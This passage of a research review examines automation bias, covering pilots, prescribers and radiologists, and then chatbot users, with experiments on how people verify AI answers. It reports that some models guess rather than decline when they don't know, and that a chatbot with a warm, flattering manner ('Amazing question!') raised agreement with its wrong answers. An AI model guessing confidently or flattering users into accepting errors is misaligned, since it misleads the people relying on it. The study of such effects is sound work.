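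Piccardi and colleagues excluded logged-in users and anyone who edited anonymously during the study from their click records, so the reference click rate of 0.29% describes people who only read. These readers still clicked references about 14 million times in the month. Some of them may have found mistakes, but any mistake they didn't correct stayed in place for the next reader.

Scrutiny also varies across articles. In the month of the study, 0.02% of articles received 10% of all page views, while half of all articles had fewer than 42 views. At the site-wide rate, an article with 42 views a month would get a reference click about once every eight months. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because less popular articles get more clicks per view. Readers can't easily tell whether anyone has checked a given sentence.

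New articles get some review. Wikipedia's editors sent some of the chemistry articles back for rewriting, for example because they were too technical, and merged others into existing pages. But when Thompson and colleagues monitored the Irish court articles, they saw only minor copyediting and formatting. Those articles may have had no mistakes, or nobody with the right knowledge may have looked for any.

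## Experiments on automation bias

Unlike Wikipedia readers, who can leave some of the checking to strangers, pilots who get a warning in mid-flight have to decide for themselves whether to believe it, often within seconds. In the 1990s, as computers took over more of the navigation and fault monitoring, aviation researchers began to study the mistakes pilots make when they rely on these systems.

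Researchers attribute two kinds of error to automation bias, the habit of letting an automated aid replace one's own search for information. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a commission error. Pilots flew a simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. When the warning system gave a false fire warning, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

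Faulty memory may explain part of this gap. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who described their decisions after simulated flights often "remembered" expected cues that had not been there.

### A simulated flight with and without an aid

To learn whether an aid makes people less watchful, researchers need to compare people who use it with people who do the same work without it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published such a comparison, with 80 students, in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

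The students used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. For half the students, an automated aid announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six.

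| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23% followed all of them.

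Even so, the aid improved the students' overall performance. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly and about six fewer on the other 12. If people kept responding at the same rates, the aid would help overall as long as it failed on less than about a fifth of events. The students could have done even better by treating each announcement as a reminder to check the gauge or map, which would have revealed every wrong instruction.

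### Wrong advice in medicine

Researchers have studied the same problem in doctors using electrocardiogram machines that print a suggested diagnosis. In a 2012 systematic review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found 74 relevant studies across aviation, healthcare and other fields. Only four, all in healthcare, were similar enough to combine. Three tested doctors' readings of electrocardiograms, and the fourth tested whether nurses could spot errors in medication orders.

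Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). In the raw totals, people made the wrong decision in 54% of cases with the faulty aid and 42% without it. Many of those who agreed with the bad advice would therefore have made the same mistake unaided. The nurses' study also fits poorly because it compared computer-generated orders with handwritten ones, not advice with no advice.

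Other studies in the review avoided this ambiguity by asking people for an answer both before and after they consulted a system. People changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of these studies, 7% of answers changed this way, but the share of correct answers still rose from 29% to 50%.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students prescribed drugs for nine fictitious patients, and each patient's list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software flagged the dangerous drug. For another three, it missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. For the rest, it gave no alerts, and the students knew this.

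| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students were told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and were asked to always double-check them against a drug reference built into the software, which they could open directly from the alert. Some students who overrode a false alert said they had found no such interaction in the reference. The patients weren't real, and students with little experience of prescribing may follow alerts more readily than practising doctors do.

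Lyell and colleagues did not report how many of the students who followed a false alert had opened the reference first. But they cite two experiments, from 2010 and 2012, in which some participants looked at all the information they needed to recognize that an aid was wrong and followed it anyway. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". In the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, *d*, the chance that a check reveals an error, can therefore be well below one even when the right page is open.

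### Radiologists and mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found that experience gave radiologists some protection against automation bias, but not much. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but attributed to an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

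| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, whose journal published the study. The most experienced group had only five people, so its advantage is uncertain.

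The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% also overstates the harm from the wrong suggestions. Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so the higher figure includes any help that the right suggestions gave. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right ones raised it by about 20. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the simulated system erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

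In a smaller study from the same review, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI system missed, the readers typically found 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. These are omission errors, as in the flight task, although the researchers had deliberately included an unusually large number of AI mistakes.

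In ordinary screening, where such mistakes are rarer, AI support has improved the overall result. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. It didn't increase the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which might have risen if readers had started to overlook cancers the system missed. Readers may still have followed some of the system's wrong suggestions.

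### Why people follow wrong advice

A person can make a commission error by never looking at the contrary evidence, or by looking at it and giving it too little weight. Skitka tried to tell these two causes apart by giving 70 students a written description of an emergency. In the scenario, a computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They repeated the choice 18 times, with different reliabilities and distances to the nearest airport.

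On average, they favoured neither source and mostly followed the more reliable one. A similar scenario about a car produced the same result. These findings suggest that students in the flight task went wrong mainly because they didn't look at the gauges. But the written scenario put the gauge readings in front of everyone, and the experiments on looking without seeing suggest that not looking is only part of the explanation.

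Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed that people shift their attention from the task the aid monitors to other tasks. This fits omission errors well, since a person watching the joystick task can't see a gauge change. The flight task only partly supported the proposal. If the aid had freed attention for steering, the students who had it should have steered better than the others, but they did not, and they reported just as much effort.

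An aid's good record may also discourage people from checking it. If the aid is nearly always right, checks rarely find errors, so even someone following the checking rule would check less often. Several experiments in Goddard's review found that people monitored highly reliable aids less well. Lyell and colleagues point out that this is a problem for designers, because making a system more accurate also makes its users less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

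People can follow an aid without believing that it is nearly perfect. Students in the flight task thought that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. However, the students answered the question about responsibility after the flights, so their behaviour may have shaped their answers.

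The evidence on workload is mixed. Goddard cites studies in which busier people relied more on an aid, and one in which harder trials made people inspect the data more closely. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor longer patient histories clearly affected automation bias. But the longer histories also barely increased errors when there were no alerts, so they may not have made the task much harder. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on how doctors and AI systems interact, does cite evidence that the bias is stronger under time pressure and in ambiguous or rare cases.

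The difficulty of checking may matter more than workload. This would fit the maze experiments described earlier, in which easier checking reduced overreliance. Sánchez suggests that AI support works well in mammography partly because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis for a complicated case takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis.

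Long use of an aid could make checking even harder if people lose the skill needed to check. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the decline.

### What reduced the errors

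Telling people to check the aid's instructions did little to help in a second experiment that Skitka reports. In it, 144 students did the flight task, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Some were told that they could check the instructions, and others that they must. A third group was also told what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

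Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member measurably reduced errors. Only the lesson about the errors helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who simply had to check and 3.84 for those who knew they could check. The lesson didn't reduce omission errors, perhaps because people have nothing to check when the system gives no instruction.

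Later summaries differ on whether such training works. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, reports that people who learned about automation bias did better than a control group in a flight simulation. Lyell and colleagues list the same kind of training among the remedies that have had little success. The difference may come partly from counting the two kinds of error together. In one recent trial, training in AI literacy also failed to protect doctors from a language model's wrong advice.

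Experiments on accountability have also had mixed results. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in a study by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of the experimental condition double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Two other experiments in Goddard's review reduced errors by making people accountable for their decisions.

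Changing the display may also reduce automation bias. Goddard cites one study in which people were less likely to follow wrong advice when it was less prominent on the screen, and another in which they relied on an aid more appropriately when it showed an updated confidence level with each piece of advice. A third study favoured displays that describe the state of the system over displays that tell the user what to do, which skip a step of the user's own reasoning.

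### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Other researchers have found people too reluctant to use good automated advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. One task was to forecast how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore seen its mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

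Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported an apparently opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise them after seeing advice. They moved further towards advice they believed came from an algorithm than towards advice they believed came from other people. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement, and experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight.

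Both results can hold because the participants had different information. In the 2019 experiments, they had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so they had only their general expectations of algorithms. In the 2015 experiments, they had seen it make mistakes and may have expected it to keep failing, while hoping that a person would improve. The alternative to the algorithm also differed, and people can think an algorithm is better than a stranger but still prefer their own judgement.

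Automation bias is compatible with both. People lose trust in an aid because of mistakes they notice, but someone who makes a commission error has usually failed to notice the aid's mistake in time. A radiologist who accepts a wrong rating and never learns the correct one has no new reason to distrust the system.

Automation bias doesn't require a preference for algorithms either. In an experiment Sánchez describes, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the accuracy of their diagnoses by a similar amount in both cases.

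The same person can therefore trust an aid too much and then too little. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire alarm and learns of the mistake after landing may hesitate at the next alarm, even if the fire is real.

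## What the older findings predict about chatbots

Chatbot users, like pilots, web searchers and Wikipedia readers, have to decide how much of a source's work to check. If the situations are similar enough, the older findings should predict what chatbot users do. Each of the six predictions below comes with a result that would refute it.

### Six predictions

1. Few people will open the pages that an AI answer cites. Wikipedia readers clicked a reference on only 0.29% of page views, and they clicked less on long articles and good ones. An answer written for the reader's own question should leave even less reason to click. The prediction is wrong if people who don't know they are being studied open a cited page for, say, one answer in ten, which is more than 30 times the Wikipedia rate. Clicks by people who only want to reach a shop or an official website shouldn't count as checking.

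2. People will take the first answer they see even when a better one is at hand. In the Dublin search experiment, the top link drew 41% of first clicks even when it led to the least relevant page. A fair test would show one group a poor AI answer above a list of good pages, and another group the same answer below the list. If both groups ended up equally well informed, the prediction would fail.

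3. Wrong answers will mislead people who would have been right alone. Medical students missed dangerous drugs more often when prescribing software gave wrong alerts than when it gave none. It would count against this prediction if people who saw a wrong AI answer did as well as people who saw no answer. Since the prediction covers only wrong answers, a chatbot could mislead people on those and still improve their overall score, as the aid in the flight simulation did.

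4. Reliance will rise with the system's reliability and with the cost of checking. People monitored highly reliable aids less well, and in the maze experiments they overrelied less when checking was easier. Either half of the prediction could fail. People might accept wrong answers just as often from a chatbot that is right 70% of the time as from one that is right 95% of the time, even after using both long enough to tell them apart. Or they might check no more often when the evidence is next to the answer than when it is several clicks away.

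5. An error that people notice will cut their trust sharply. In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, people who had watched a model make mistakes were less willing to use it. "Sharply" needs a benchmark. Suppose a reader starts with no idea how reliable a chatbot is and then sees 19 right answers. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the chance that the next answer is right is 20 in 21, or 95%. If the 20th answer is wrong, the chance falls to 20 in 22, or 91%. The prediction fails if readers who discover that error lower their own estimates by only about four points.

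6. People will voice distrust of chatbots in general while accepting their particular answers. Pilots who had shut down an engine because of a false warning later said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Acceptance alone doesn't prove this prediction, because someone who thinks that 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong can still reasonably accept each one as probably right. The better test is to compare people. If those who say they distrust chatbots accept far fewer answers than those who say they trust them, the prediction is wrong.

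The fourth prediction doesn't imply that people are making a mistake. If the chatbot in the traveller example made errors 1% of the time instead of 5%, the three-minute check would be worth making only if a wrong answer would lose the traveller more than 375 minutes, up from 75. But people who check less lose part of the benefit of the better system. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its user catches half of them, so the user accepts five wrong answers. If a newer model gets only four wrong but the user has stopped checking, the user accepts all four, which is only 20% fewer than before even though the model makes 60% fewer errors.

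### Where the older findings disagree

Findings differ across the three literatures on whether people notice a drop in quality. Cornell students looked further down the page when Google's results were in reverse order, but none suspected manipulation. Car experts trusted an encyclopedia article less when it contained many errors, but novices did not. Students in the flight simulation followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, even though the correct readings were on the same screen.

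"Quality" meant different things in these experiments. On the reversed search pages, the top results were less relevant, and readers can judge relevance themselves because they know what they are looking for. In the other two cases, the information was false, and people had to know the subject or check another source to notice. Chatbot users will therefore probably notice when a reply doesn't address their question but often miss a false statement in a reply that does.

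The evidence also conflicts on whether people check more when more is at stake, so the fourth prediction covers only the effort of checking. Larger payments reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. But Wikipedia readers didn't clearly check medical articles more than other articles, and making people accountable for their decisions reduced errors in only some automation experiments.

The findings also differ on how well checking works. In the flight simulation, checking the gauges and map would have exposed every wrong instruction, but searching the web often made people more likely to believe false news articles. A chatbot user who checks an answer against another page is usually closer to the second situation, because that page may also be wrong.

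### How chatbots differ from the older systems

A search engine lists competing pages, while a chatbot usually gives one answer. Without a list there is no position bias in the strict sense, and a user who wants a second opinion has to look for one. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, observed how 30 adults handled this in the summer of 2023. The participants used both Google and Microsoft's Bing-Chat, now called Copilot, to research questions such as whether a friend should buy a juice "detox" kit.

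On Google, all 30 participants consulted at least three sources. With Bing-Chat, half opened pages that it cited, to see whether it had summarised them accurately, not to judge the pages themselves. Someone who checks this way can catch a misquoted source but can't tell whether the chatbot chose poor sources or left out a better one. The high rate of opening sources is weak evidence about the first prediction, because the participants were sharing their screens with the researchers.

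A chatbot also writes new text for each user, so no earlier reader has corrected it. A user who catches a mistake may get a better reply in that conversation, but the next person to ask can get the same mistake. The company may use complaints to improve the model, but that is slower and less certain than editing a sentence on Wikipedia. So even if chatbot users opened sources as often as Wikipedia readers do, their checks would protect fewer people.

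Because a chatbot writes a new answer each time, a reader can easily test it by asking the same question again in a new conversation. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

Because chatbots converse, people may apply the norms of human conversation to them. We normally assume that someone who tells us something has a reason to believe it, and asking for proof can seem rude. We don't extend the same courtesy to a gauge or a list of links. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans, of whom 113 used both ChatGPT and Google daily and 60 used Google daily but ChatGPT less often. On five-point scales, the first group rated ChatGPT as more human-like than the second group did (3.97 compared with 3.03) and more trustworthy (4.30 compared with 3.47).

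The first group also agreed more strongly that they would prefer ChatGPT because it is conversational, "despite incorrect or misleading information" (3.48 compared with 2.68). That question combines a preference with a risk, so some people may have answered only about the preference. The survey also can't show whether a human-like manner creates trust, since people who already like ChatGPT may use it more and describe it more warmly.

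Conversation could weaken the fifth prediction. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it seemed more human. But some people may trust a chatbot because it is a machine. Many people Dabran-Zivan and colleagues interviewed relied on a "machine heuristic", the belief that machines are more objective than people.

Users can also ask a chatbot to justify its answer, which they can't do with a gauge. The ordinary traveller from the earlier example faces a 5% chance of error and would lose an hour to a wrong answer. If asking "How do you know?" and reading the reply takes half a minute, it is worth doing as long as it exposes more than one in six errors. This assumes that the reply never makes a wrong answer more convincing or leads the traveller to reject a right one. The justification comes from the same model as the answer, so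 both may contain the same mistake.

People may also not think to ask a chatbot about its sources. Everyone in the 2023 study asked Bing-Chat at least two questions about the topic, but nobody asked about its sources' expertise or why it had chosen them. Chatbots were new then, and 77% of internet users in the participants' country had heard of generative AI but never used it. People with more practice may question chatbots more.

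### Uneven reliability

An automated aid usually does one job, so its users can learn how often it fails. A chatbot answers questions on every subject, and its accuracy on one may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The leading models in these fields came from three different companies. General ability was also a poor guide to reliability, since an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, gave more reliable answers than some newer models that did better on other tests.

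This complicates the fourth and fifth predictions. A chemist who has seen a chatbot answer 50 chemistry questions correctly may rely on it for tax law, where it could be much worse. If the chemist catches a chemistry mistake, they may or may not also trust its tax advice less. The experiments on automated aids offer little guidance, because participants mostly used an aid for one kind of task.

Models also differ in how they handle questions they can't answer correctly, with some usually declining and others guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the same test, measures guessing by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered only partly or declined to answer.

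In autumn 2026, this guessing rate ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports the lowest rate, 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon was next at 11%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both at 50%. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports the highest rate, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

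These rates cover only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. If a model answered 65 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean about 21 wrong answers (59% of the other 35). The table converts some published rates into answers per 100 questions. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

| Model and test date | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
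|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at high effort, November 2025 | 81% | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 51% | 63 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | 15% | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 (revised questions) | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |

In September, GPT-6 Astra gave more right answers than Argon but also more than twice as many wrong ones. Excluding partly right answers, about 23% of the answers Astra gave were wrong, compared with 13% of Argon's. Readers who can easily check answers might prefer Astra, but others might do better with Argon, which more often refers them elsewhere.

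The numbers of wrong answers on the test don't measure how often chatbots err in daily use. Everyday error rates are probably lower, because the test questions are hard enough that only an expert would be likely to know the answers, and the models can't search the web. On the other hand, the test includes an instruction to answer only when confident, which most users don't give.

The rates also depend on which questions are asked. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% when Artificial Analysis revised the test in October, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 4% and 59% is too wide to dismiss.

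Users have little time to learn such differences. In November, Google replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon in its Gemini app (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*). Someone who had learned when to rely on Argon couldn't assume that Neon would admit ignorance as often.

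## Experiments that compare chatbots with search engines and encyclopedias

The older findings may not apply to chatbots if people read AI answers differently from web pages. The cleanest test is to show everyone the same words and change only how they are presented.

### The same text in three forms

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments with 1,222 participants in the UK. Participants received short answers to general questions, such as what appendicitis is or how many people died on the Titanic. One group read the answers on a static encyclopedia page, another watched a screen recording of a chatbot typing them out, and a third watched a video of a voice assistant speaking them.

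Half the answers each person saw were accurate. The researchers put two to four mistakes into each of the others, including some that a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it wouldn't notice them. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was, so discernment here is the gap between their ratings of accurate and faulty answers.

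The first experiment, in June 2023, had 556 participants and used the real layouts of Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa. Discernment was clearly worse with the voice assistant than with the static page. The difference between the chatbot and the static page was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). In the second experiment, in October 2023, 666 participants saw four of the six original questions. Discernment was worse with both the chatbot (p = 0.03) and the voice assistant than with the static page.

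These results are compatible, since a small real effect can easily show up in one experiment of this size and not in another. The researchers had predicted the chatbot effect before the second experiment, which makes it more convincing than a chance discovery. One of the two questions they dropped was about the number of bones in the human body. In the first experiment, people who got that answer from the chatbot or the voice assistant had found the faulty version slightly more credible than the accurate one, so dropping the question should have made a difference harder to find. Still, one null result and one modest positive result are weaker evidence against typed chat than the two clear results against voice.

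Half the participants in the second experiment saw generic versions without the Wikipedia, ChatGPT or Alexa name, and this made no detectable difference to the pattern of results. In the earlier study, by contrast, American children judged identical text by the name of the encyclopedia on the page.

The conversational form might matter even if the name doesn't. Participants rated how much they felt they were dealing with an intelligent being, which psychologists call social presence. On a seven-point scale, the static page averaged about 2.5 in both experiments, while the chatbot averaged 3.7 and 3.5. People who reported more social presence also found the answers more credible. That fits the idea that we give a conversation partner the benefit of the doubt, but the researchers didn't vary social presence separately, so something else about the chatbot may be responsible. It could be the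 typing, which kept people from reading at their own pace, although they found the typed and static text about equally easy to process.

When asked how trustworthy each kind of source was in general, participants rated online encyclopedias highest, even though they found the same text more credible when a chatbot or voice assistant delivered it. This fits the sixth prediction, but the comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show whether the people who most distrusted chatbots also accepted the faulty answers.

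Measures of stated trust give inconsistent results across studies. In *Trusting the Search* (2024), by Sun, Ma and colleagues, 21 people in a university laboratory looked up health questions with Google and with ChatGPT, which then ran on a version of GPT-4 that couldn't browse the web. They trusted ChatGPT's information more (4.05 compared with 3.77 on a five-point scale). A later experiment by Li and Aral, however, found lower average trust in AI search than in ordinary search. Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether the information was right, so the higher trust in ChatGPT may have been deserved. Despite that higher trust, participants' stated intentions to use each tool for health questions were nearly the same (3.52 and 3.57).

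The main limitation of the experiments by Anderl and colleagues is that participants only watched, without choosing the questions or being able to ask their own. The researchers expect conversation to have a stronger effect when people take part in it, but a real user could also ask the chatbot to explain a claim, such as why a loud noise would keep a wolf from noticing anyone. The analysis also left out the 94 people, about 7% of those recruited, who admitted to looking the facts up. That share didn't differ clearly between the three forms.

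### Choosing a car

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when they ask the questions themselves. They gave 90 Americans a series of shopping decisions in which participants chose between two sport utility vehicles for a delivery business by working out which had more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine built on Bing, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, the best OpenAI model available to the researchers in spring 2023. The tool answered each query in writing but couldn't hold a conversation, so the experiment compares a single written answer with a list of links.

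The tool was usually right on the first four tasks. For the fifth, the researchers picked a vehicle that the model tended to get wrong, the Toyota 4Runner. The model often gave its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
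| Right choices, fifth task | 93% | 47% |

People with the language model worked twice as fast as people with the search engine and were just as accurate until the model made a mistake. Their accuracy then fell to half that of the search engine group, as the third prediction would suggest. They rated the model's results as no less reliable than the search engine's, so most of them probably never noticed the error.

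Of the 51 people who used the language model, 24 chose correctly on the last task and 27 chose wrongly, and every choice matched the model's answer. Success depended on how they had asked. Most people who sent one query and got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, whereas those who put it in their own words tended to get a right answer. All 11 people who sent at least four queries got accurate information. But nobody who received a wrong answer went on to refine the question or look up one of the vehicles separately.

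The 47% is a poor guide to everyday accuracy because the researchers chose the task for its difficulty. Suppose one decision in 20 were like the fifth task and the rest were like the first four, with the tools equally accurate on those. Over 100 decisions, the language model would save 180 minutes and cause about 2.3 extra wrong choices, or one for every 78 minutes saved. That trade-off is worthwhile for someone choosing a film but not for someone buying a car.

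In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether colour highlighting could make people double-check answers. All 120 participants used a tool built on GPT-3, an older model that reported a probability for each number it wrote. One group saw plain text, a second saw numbers with a probability above 50% highlighted in green and the rest in red, and a third saw only the red highlighting. On the last of three tasks, where the first answer was likely to be wrong, 26% of participants chose correctly with plain text, 58% with both colours and 53% with red alone.

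The highlighting worked by prompting people to check. Among participants who began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 with highlighting sent a useful follow-up query on the second task, when the tool was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, when it was wrong. With plain text, only 2 of 19 followed up on either task. The three groups rated the tool's reliability similarly (4.1 with plain text, 4.0 with both colours and 3.8 with red), so a survey of trust would have missed most of the effect.

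However, the researchers made checking unusually rewarding. They supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last task, so the red numbers were good warnings and anyone who asked again was likely to get the correct answer. In ordinary use, a model can give a wrong answer confidently and repeat it when asked again.

### Search results beside the answer

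Participants in the first car experiment had either a search engine or a language model, whereas Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested what happens when people see an AI answer and search results together. In August 2024, they used GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write true, slightly false and grossly false answers to everyday questions. For a question about swallowed gum, the slightly false answer was that it can often block the intestines, and the grossly false one was that it wraps itself around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

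Each of the 560 American participants rated the accuracy of nine answers from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw pictures of the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a Google search, using a ready-made query that they could edit, and upload a screenshot. Because this group had to search, the experiment measures the effect of searching but not how many people would choose to search.

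| | True answers | Slightly false | Grossly false | True minus slightly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 |
| Three results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 |

Both kinds of search results roughly doubled discernment between true and slightly false answers, whereas in the false-news experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching often raised belief in false articles. The difference is probably due to the quality of what people found. The results contained at least one correct answer in about 91% of cases, and the questions were about well-covered topics such as gum, not breaking news.

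Only people who searched for themselves rated the true answers higher. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI system supplies evidence for its own answer. But those who ran a search could open the pages and read on, while the others saw only pictures of the results. This difference could explain the finding just as well.

Search results didn't make people good at spotting small errors. Slightly false answers still scored about 3.4, above the middle of the scale. Participants who saw or ran searches also rated the model lower afterwards (about 3.3 compared with 3.55 on a five-point scale), which gives companies a commercial reason not to offer search results.

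### Free to check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied how people use a chatbot when they can also use a search engine but don't have to. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question appeared beside an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which could search the web and gave links. The researchers arranged for three of these answers to be right and three wrong. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button for Google results or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

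The researchers had planned to use a public collection of questions that two chatbots had both failed to answer correctly. Newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote five of the six questions themselves. Errors like those that misled car buyers in 2023 had become harder to find, but people still followed the wrong answers that remained. With other measured factors held constant, the odds that a participant answered correctly were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Since the researchers decided which answers would be wrong, this is strong evidence that the chatbot's answer influenced people who had a search engine one click away.

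In the study, 87% of participants used at least one checking tool, but this includes people who only sent another message to the same chatbot. For all six questions, 82 people opened at least one ordinary web page, while 63 never opened any. Only about 1% of the ordinary pages people opened were ones the chatbot had linked to.

Whether the chatbot was right made no clear difference to whether people checked its answers. Their general trust in chatbots mattered more. Those who trusted chatbots were less likely to open other sources and more likely to send messages to the chatbot they were meant to be checking. Yazan and colleagues treat this as an effect of prior trust, but they asked about trust after the task. Checking may also have affected trust, since someone who caught three mistakes may have trusted chatbots less as a result.

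Some participants trusted the chatbot too little. Those who thought a question was too hard for it were much more likely to reject its answer. This helped them avoid some of its mistakes, but they also rejected correct answers, and the net effect was slightly lower accuracy across all six questions.

People probably check less often at home than they did in the experiment. Participants knew that the extension was recording them, had a search button in front of them and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Many people also abandoned the survey when they learned about the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

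### Warm and neutral chatbots

In the same experiment, half of the participants had a chatbot with a warm manner, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The other half got the same information in a neutral tone. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high in the warm group. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one.

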